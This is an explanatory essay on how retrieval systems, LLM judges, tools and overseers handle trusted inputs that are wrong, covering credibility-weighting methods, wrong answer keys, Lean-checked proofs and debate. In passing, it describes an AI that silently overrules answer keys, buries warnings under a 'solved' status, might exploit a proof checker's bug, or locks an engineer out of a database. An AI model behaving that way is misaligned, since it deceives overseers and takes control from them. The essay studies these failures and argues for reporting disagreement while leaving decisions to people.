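Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, change the model's attention instead of training it. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine how much each word in the input affects the processing of later words. CrAM multiplies the attention to every word in a document by a number based on the document's credibility score:

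Multiplier = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then rescales the attention weights so they still add up to 1. It does this only in the heads that contribute most to wrong answers, which the researchers found by testing each head on 100 questions with a false document.

In the main test, the model received four Wikipedia passages and one false news article with each question from Natural Questions (NQ) or TriviaQA. The scores were either perfect (10 for each true passage and 1 for the false article) or assigned by GPT-3.5. The last column shows results with only the four true passages.

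| Model and questions | No defence | CrAM, GPT-3.5's scores | CrAM, perfect scores | No false article |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen1.5-7B, NQ | 10.5% | 23.1% | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 25.0% | 52.1% | 52.9% | 55.3% |
| Llama2-13B, NQ | 11.9% | 25.1% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | 28.0% | 56.2% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama3-8B, NQ | 16.0% | 30.7% | 36.9% | 33.1% |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 36.8% | 62.2% | 64.4% | 64.3% |

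CrAM recovers most of the accuracy lost to the false article. But a system with perfect scores could delete the article instead, which would give the results in the last column. CrAM clearly beats deletion on NQ but not on TriviaQA. Its advantage on NQ may arise because some false articles mention the right answer in order to deny it. With GPT-3.5's imperfect scores, CrAM was 1.4 to 4.5 points better than deleting documents that scored below a threshold, probably because deletion sometimes removes a good document.

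The formula also has a flaw that this test couldn't reveal. It always gives the lowest-scoring document a multiplier of 0. If four sound documents score 10, 10, 10 and 9, the affected heads ignore the last one.

### One agent for each document

MADAM-RAG, the system presented in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), handles conflicting documents without scoring their sources. It gives each retrieved document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The agents read the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

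This arrangement is meant for conflicts in which more than one answer is right. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, the system should give one year for the basketball player and another for the professor of the same name, and leave out a false year that someone has planted. A system that always gave a single answer would omit a correct one.

The researchers tested three models on FaithEval, which contains false documents; AmbigDocs, which contains ambiguous names; and their own RAMDocs, which combines both with irrelevant documents. A response counted as correct only if it included every correct answer and no false ones. Each cell gives the score with all documents in one prompt, followed by the score with MADAM-RAG.

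| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 / 43.1 | 54.2 / 58.2 | 32.6 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 / 57.7 | 41.2 / 52.7 | 20.6 / 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 / 38.5 | 51.5 / 63.0 | 25.0 / 28.0 |

The gains are large when a test contains one kind of conflict and small on RAMDocs, which is closest to a real search. All the methods got worse as the researchers added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. Each added document has its own agent arguing for that answer, so separating the documents doesn't stop repetition from counting as support. These models date from 2024, and stronger ones may debate better.

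### Which systems check the claim

RA-RAG and Knowledge-Based Trust mostly check a source's earlier claims, by comparing them with other sources. The results form a track record, which Goldman thought might be the best kind of evidence for a novice. When the systems use this record to judge a new claim, they are deferring to the claim's source. This is better founded than deferring to a famous name, but the new claim itself is tested only by the vote among the sources that happen to address it.

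Pan and colleagues' labels combine relevance, age and reputation, none of which tests the claim itself. Hwang and colleagues object that obscure sources have no reputation to judge them by. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a newer system that doesn't check claims either. It ranks documents partly by reliability values that its designers set by hand for each type of source. On 120 health documents, the share of relevant results in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the average retrieval of planted misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28.

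CrAM depends on the accuracy of the scores it receives. When GPT-3.5 rates a document by reading it, it checks the content against its own parametric knowledge. Hwang and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of retrieval, which is to supply what the model doesn't know. The objection is strongest for recent events and weaker for settled facts, where a capable model may well notice that a document is wrong.

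MADAM-RAG comes closer to a content check because its agents compare the documents' claims. But if two documents conflict and neither includes supporting reasons, the agents must rely mostly on what they learned in training.

Several systems from 2026 examine content more closely. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into triples and has a language model rate each triple's credibility. It combines this rating with relevance to the question, keeps the best triples and links them into chains of reasoning. It outperformed earlier methods on three sets of multi-step questions with planted misinformation. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) gives the model separate signals for a passage's similarity to the question, its factual consistency and whether the question is answerable. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) estimates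 confidence for each document on the question at hand, which takes more computation as the number of documents grows.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) detects contradictions between sources, such as an older guideline that recommends 400 units of vitamin D and a newer one that recommends 600 to 800, and calculates how credible each source is. Its credibility formula outperformed hand-made rules by 7.1%. These systems were evaluated on different tests, so their results don't show which is strongest, but ReliableRAG is the best suited to finding one false statement in a good document.

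### When the scores mislead

Truth discovery fails most easily when sources copy from each other. Suppose site C in the bridge example had copied all of site B's dates. B and C would then outvote A on four of the six bridges in the first round. A's reliability would be 0.33 and its weight 0, while B and C would each have a weight of 2. More rounds would change nothing, so the method would accept the copied dates for all four bridges.

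A system could look for copying and count copies once. *SmartMTD* (Fang, 2017) builds graphs of relations between sources to detect malicious agreement, and allows a question to have several true answers. Shared mistakes can reveal copying, as they did with the glacier table, but the system has to know which answers are mistakes. Dong and colleagues cite several methods for detecting copies and say that applying them to billions of pages was still an open problem. Training a model to resist repetition, as Schuster and colleagues did, doesn't help when the copies have already raised the source's score.

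A single score also hides differences between subjects. Suppose a medical site makes 900 claims about diseases, 95% of them right, and 100 about history, half of them right. Its overall reliability is 90.5%, so a system using that score will trust its claims about history far too much. Knowledge-Based Trust can score a site separately for each kind of fact, such as dates of birth. But its programs extracted only one triple from each of more than a billion pages, which is too little to judge a page by. When a page or subject has fewer than five triples, the method can merge it with others from the same website, which gives the score more evidence but makes it less specific.

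The problem is worse for new sources. A page with no record may inherit its website's score, which would have raised the scores of the invented papers on bixonimania, since they appeared on an established preprint server. Scoring a new source only on its own claims is also risky. In RA-RAG, a source that has answered a single test question correctly has a reliability of 1.00, the same as one that has answered 200 correctly. One remedy is to start every source with an imaginary record, such as eight right answers out of ten, so that one correct answer raises its reliability only from 0.80 to 0.82. But a system that consults only the four highest-scoring sources may still never consult a new site that has an important correction.

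A source's high score can also lead a system to accept a false claim. Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacker may use a trusted account to spread falsehoods, and the account's weight will stay high until the operator estimates it again. More often, a good source makes a mistake. Suppose the IPCC chapter has an accuracy of 0.97 and gives the Pindari Glacier's retreat as 135.2 metres a year, while two independent sites with an accuracy of 0.6 give the correct 23.5. With ten possible wrong answers, the voting formula from Knowledge-Based Trust gives the false figure a probability of 0.58 and the correct one 0.40.

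Scoring individual claims may not solve this. ReliableRAG would probably put the glacier's total retreat and its yearly average into separate triples. A model that rates one triple at a time then can't detect that the numbers are inconsistent, and few models will have memorized how fast this glacier was retreating. To catch the mistake, the system would have to keep the row together and divide the total by the number of years.

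## Oversight when a trusted input is wrong

People who supervise AI systems also rely on inputs they rarely question: the answer key behind a grade, the output of a tool, an official document, and the factual statements of whoever is in charge. A mistake in one of these can do more damage than a mistake on a web page, because the system judges everything else against it.

### Judges with a wrong answer key

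Developers often have one language model, called a judge, grade another model's answers against an answer key. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90, and one that has memorised the key scores 100. If the developer also uses the grades as rewards in training, the first model will learn to give the 10 wrong answers.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found errors in the answer keys that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. Of the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 had a wrong or inconsistent key. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 wrote down the right formula but made an arithmetic mistake and concluded that the area was 0, so the three points formed no triangle.

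The researchers corrected these keys and had finance experts write 160 harder questions with answer keys. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts marked each answer. Five of the models then acted as judges, with no key, a key they had written themselves, or a human-written key. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the analysts about which of two answers was correct, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

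| Judge | Could answer: no key | Could answer: own key | Could answer: human key | Couldn't answer: no key | Couldn't answer: own key | Couldn't answer: human key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
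| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A judge that can't answer a question therefore grades answers to it poorly unless someone supplies a good answer key. On such questions, none of the five judges did better with a key it had written itself, and four did worse, because each was comparing answers with its own mistake.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges wrong keys. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with the analysts was 0.69 with a human-written key, 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with a wrong one. A slightly wrong key could do more harm than one taken from an unrelated question. The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, as expected if they were following the key. When they accepted an answer that contradicted the key, they had usually misread the answer or the key, but occasionally a judge noticed that the key was wrong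 and overruled it.

### Judges that overrule the key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges overruled keys far more often, because the keys were much more obviously wrong. In four datasets, they replaced the correct answers with either plausible alternatives or random answers of the same type. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the plausible replacement for Gianluigi Buffon was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the random one was Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football. Thirteen judges then graded two answers under each key, one that matched the original key and one that matched the replacement. The study counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the key the judge was given, whether original or replacement.

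On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original answer keys to 49.8% with random replacements. A judge that ignored the replacement key and graded from memory would have scored 0%, because it would have rejected the answer that matched the key and accepted the one that didn't. A judge that accepted an answer only if it fitted both the key and its own knowledge would have rejected everything and scored 50%. GPT-4o's score fits the second description better, and Lee and colleagues found that judges did worst on answers that matched the replacement key, so GPT-4o wasn't simply guessing.

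With plausible replacements, GPT-4o still scored 77.1%. Real mistakes in keys are usually plausible, so they are the kind a judge is most likely to enforce. Further tests support the explanation that judges overrule a key when they are confident of a different answer. The drop in accuracy almost vanished when the replacement key matched what the judge already believed, and it was smaller for facts that change quickly.

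Asking GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key reduced its drop in accuracy on SciQ's random keys from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points, which put its accuracy below 50%. For accuracy to be that low, it must sometimes have accepted the true answer even though the key contradicted it.

GPT-5 followed the replacement keys at least 95% of the time in every test, including the absurd ones. Lee and colleagues count this as success because they define a judge's job as grading against the key it is given, but it is a failure for a developer who wants to find out whether the key is right. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was given the correct answers to questions about solar cells and agreed with them 99.4% of the time. Nobody tested it there with faulty keys,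 but a judge that follows good keys so closely may well enforce a bad one.

A judge can grade by the answer key and record in a separate field that the key seems wrong. The developer then gets consistent grades and a list of keys to check. If the judge silently overrules a key instead, the developer can't interpret the grades.

### Tools that fail without an error message

When a tool returns a wrong number, an AI agent may write it to a file, use it in the next calculation and base a decision on the result. By then nothing shows where the number came from. For example, the program that checked AI papers for mistakes reported a correct formula as wrong because its conversion software had dropped a square root sign.

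In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. The models often repeated those results for sums they could do unaided, though a warning that the tool might be faulty helped. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is now.

Askell and colleagues allow Claude to trust a well-established tool unless there is "clear evidence" of a fault. This is a sensible default, since such tools are right far more often than a model's mental arithmetic. But when a calculator fails silently, that evidence appears only if somebody looks for it. Suppose an agent divides 2,840 by 121 and gets 234.7. A rough estimate would catch the error, since the answer should be a little over 20. If the calculator returned 25.3 instead of 23.5, the estimate would miss the swapped digits, but multiplying back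 would give about 3,061 rather than 2,840. Both checks take far less work than tracing a wrong number through twenty later steps.

### A proof accepted by machine

In mathematics, a tool can now almost completely replace trust in an author. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge also published no conventional paper, only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

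People may have looked at the proof promptly because of his reputation, but they didn't need to rely on that reputation. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement was correct, that the code proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also reported that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contained no extra assumption in place of a missing step.

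This is the closest real case to Yudkowsky's claim that an argument screens off its author. Someone who knows that the proof passes these checks learns almost nothing more from Alpöge's credentials. But she must still trust the formal statement and the checker.

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement without confirming that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Setting every variable but the exponent to zero refutes it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of 290 theorems the code doesn't state the paper's main result. The code for one of them, a conjecture open since 1960, proves only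 a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume it did.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had examined it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The statement in another recent proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that it had been proved. That is reasonable evidence, since a badly garbled statement would probably be unprovable, but it is much weaker than an expert's reading.

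The checker could be faulty too. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to accept or reject proofs, and in 2026 people using AI found bugs in it. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner knew of no agent that had done so without being asked. One remedy is to use several checkers written by different people. Another is con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

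These checkers aren't fully independent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) also allows for a bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A second version, written in Rust, guards against this because the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

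Most people can't run any of these checks. When Xena's author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Everyone else still defers to those who ran the checks, but they are deferring to many people who would have gained by finding a fault and who used programs that others can rerun.

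A successful check also does not explain the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently confirmed the code and began a human-readable guide. The guide's 265-page second draft still reduced the main step to thirteen unproved hypotheses, although the Lean code proves the whole theorem. For a time at least, mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true without understanding why.

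### Genuine quotations from a mistaken document

Few official documents can be checked this way, so overseers often only confirm that a document contains the words attributed to it. One oversight method that can use this check is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and a program marked which of their quotations matched the text.

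Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, in which a single model argued for one answer and the judge could only question it. In 74 cases, the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Even a judge who suspects that something is missing can't tell an honest consultant with no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who is hiding it. In a debate, the rival debater has a reason to produce that evidence. Most mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations.

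This experiment couldn't test what happens when the document is wrong, because an answer counted as right if it was true in the story. Suppose two debaters argue over the Pindari Glacier and have only the IPCC's first printing. One quotes the average of 135.2 metres a year, and the program marks the quotation as genuine. The other can win by quoting the distance and the dates from the same row and asking the judge to divide the distance by the number of years. But if the surveyors had measured the distance wrongly, neither debater could show the error by quoting the chapter, and both would be arguing from genuine but false text. A verification mark can make this worse if the judge takes it to mean that the sentence is true.

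Official wording can also be too narrow a standard. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with human evaluators on Korean legal questions and found that they agreed 88.3% of the time. When the official answer was short, the judge tended to mark down responses that gave more specific details, because it treated the official answer as the gold standard. These official answers were correct but incomplete, and good responses lost marks much as they would have if the answers had been wrong.

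### Modelling a statement apart from the fact

The program that checks quotations in a debate confirms that someone wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building this distinction into an AI system's model of the world. Their design, called Scientist AI, would explain what it observes instead of pursuing goals. When it reads a text that says X, it observes only that someone said X. Whether X is true is a separate, hidden variable whose probability the system has to estimate.

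An ordinary language model has no built-in division between what a source says and what is true, because its main training rewards it for predicting what people write. If people often repeat a false claim, repeating it is a good prediction. A system of the kind that Bengio and colleagues describe could give a probability near 1 to "the IPCC printed 135.2" and near 0 to "the glacier retreated 135.2 metres a year". It would connect the two through possible reasons for the panel to print that figure, such as a correct calculation, a slip or a copied mistake.

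When the IPCC issues its correction, a system that keeps the statements separate can lower its belief in the figure, keep a record that the first printing contained it, and look for other texts that copied it. When 20 websites repeat a claim, the system can explain 19 of the statements as copies and not count them as evidence.

Text alone may not show whether sources agree because they are all correct or because they all copied one error, since both explanations can account for the same sentences equally well. Truth discovery fails in the same way when sources copy one another. The system therefore needs to check some claims by other means, such as calculations, later observations or machine-checked theorems, so that it can learn how often different kinds of statement turn out to be true. Even a system with the right structure would need good estimates of how people come to be mistaken.

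### When the overseer is mistaken

An overseer's factual statement is harder to question than one in a document because it often comes with an instruction. A company might tell its assistant to offer refunds within 30 days "as the law requires", when the law allows 60. If the sentence is in the system prompt, the assistant may repeat the mistake in every conversation, and customers can't see where it came from.

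The evidence on how models respond to such statements is mostly indirect. The closest experiments are by Slocum and colleagues, who put false claims in standing instructions, and Kumar and Chopra, who tested user endorsements. Neither experiment had a model act for an overseer who was sincerely mistaken.

Developers' rules cover which instructions an assistant should follow in more detail than which sources it should believe. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the chain of command determines "which instructions should apply in a given situation". The Model Spec itself gives tool outputs "no authority". An assistant that treated this ranking as a guide to accuracy could doubt a database because its outputs lack authority, or accept an operator's mistaken account of the law because operators can give it instructions.

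Askell and colleagues separate the questions more explicitly. They want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, but this doesn't require Claude to believe whatever its overseers believe. It may disagree with its overseers, including Anthropic, and should express the disagreement "through legitimate channels". In the refund case, the assistant could tell the company that the period appears to be 60 days. If it can't reach the company, it can at least avoid assuring a customer that the law gives her only 30 days.

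### Checking first and looking at the name afterwards

The experiments suggest one practical rule, among others, which is to judge the content before seeing the source. An operator can arrange this by removing names from the input. But removing them permanently would discard evidence that is most useful to a reader who can't judge the content.

It is better for the system to check the content first, record the result, and only then weigh it against the source's reliability. The order makes no mathematical difference, but checking first keeps the source's name from influencing how carefully the system checks. If the claim is still probably right after both steps, the system should report its doubt rather than replace the claim.

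Deriving the answer independently is the most thorough check, but it depends on the system's ability. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question themselves before grading someone else's answer. Judges whose own answers were right became much better at spotting wrong ones. Judges that were confidently wrong graded against their own mistakes and penalised correct answers, as the judges with self-written keys did.

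This risk is much smaller if the independent answer only triggers a human review. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and a model answers 90% of the questions correctly. Suppose also that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the keys and that it never gives the same wrong answer as a key. The model will disagree with 95 good keys and all 50 bad ones. A reviewer who checks those 145 keys, about a seventh of the set, can find every bad one. In reality the review will miss some, because the model may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

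### Reporting doubts and spending attention on them

When an AI system disagrees with a trusted source, it should report the disputed claim, its own answer, how it checked the claim and how confident it is. The report also has to be somewhere the overseer will see it, unlike the warnings about impossible engineering problems that models put in replies with the status "solved". The system should not report every slight doubt, because people will stop reading the reports.

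Stakes can determine which doubts go to a person. If *p* is the probability that a claim is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on it and *c* is the cost of a review that would settle the matter, a review is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs $20. A claim with a 34% chance of being wrong, about the rate among the 145 disputed keys, is worth reviewing if a mistake would cost more than about $59. If the chance is only 0.3%, the mistake would have to cost more than about $6,700. A drug dose may therefore need a second look even when it comes from an excellent reference and no check has flagged it, while a doubtful date in a trivia quiz may not. This calculation overstates the value of a review if the reviewer is likely to defer to the same source.

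Correcting an input after someone confirms a mistake doesn't correct the answers, grades and stored summaries that already used it. Operators could limit the damage by recording which outputs used each input and redoing them after a correction. Lean's users get something close to this automatically, because a proof that depends on a changed definition has to compile again. Similarly, a developer who corrects an answer key can regrade old answers. If the faulty grades also served as training rewards, regrading won't change what the model learned, so the developer would have to retrain it or test whether the mistake persists.

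### Disagreement without disobedience

An objection to this is that an AI system that overrides inputs its overseers trust may be more dangerous than one that sometimes repeats their mistakes. It could be confidently wrong, as models often are about events after their training. An attacker could feed it false evidence against its overseers. A system with bad aims could also use a supposed factual error as an excuse to ignore an instruction, and overseers might not be able to tell this from an honest correction.

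The objection is right about overriding, but a system can disagree about a fact and still leave the decision to a person. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to delete a database because it holds only test data, and the agent finds recent customer orders in it. The agent should tell her what it found, quote a few of the records, and wait for her to confirm. She may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the orders are copies made for testing. Deleting the database without comment would be blind deference, while locking her out to protect the data would be dangerous disobedience, because it would stop her from acting even if the agent had misread the evidence.

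This is easier if the agent separates what it was told from what is true. It can be certain that the engineer gave an instruction and said the data was for testing, but still be unsure whether the data is for testing. Her authority affects what the agent may do, but whether it should believe her depends partly on how reliable she is about this database. She can also check the agent's report against the records, so a false excuse is easier to expose than a silent refusal.

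The distinction is less clear when a statement is itself the action. A judge's grade can determine which model a company releases, and a medical assistant's answer can determine which dose a patient takes. If an assistant doubts the dose in its instructions, it shouldn't state the figure as its own belief, but it can attribute the figure to the operator and refer the patient to a pharmacist. A system can also influence a decision through what it chooses to report, so overseers need samples of the inputs it accepted as well as those it questioned. When there is no time to ask, the agent should prefer the step that people can most easily undo. That usually means waiting when the agent is working on a database, but not when a patient needs treatment at once.

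If people make the final decision, they will sometimes make the wrong one. The IPCC's writing team did this when it left the contradiction about 2035 in the glacier chapter despite its reviewer's comment. An AI reviewer that behaved as recommended here could also have failed to get the contradiction fixed. It could have raised the problem again or asked for a second editor to look at it, but it should not have rewritten the chapter without telling the team.
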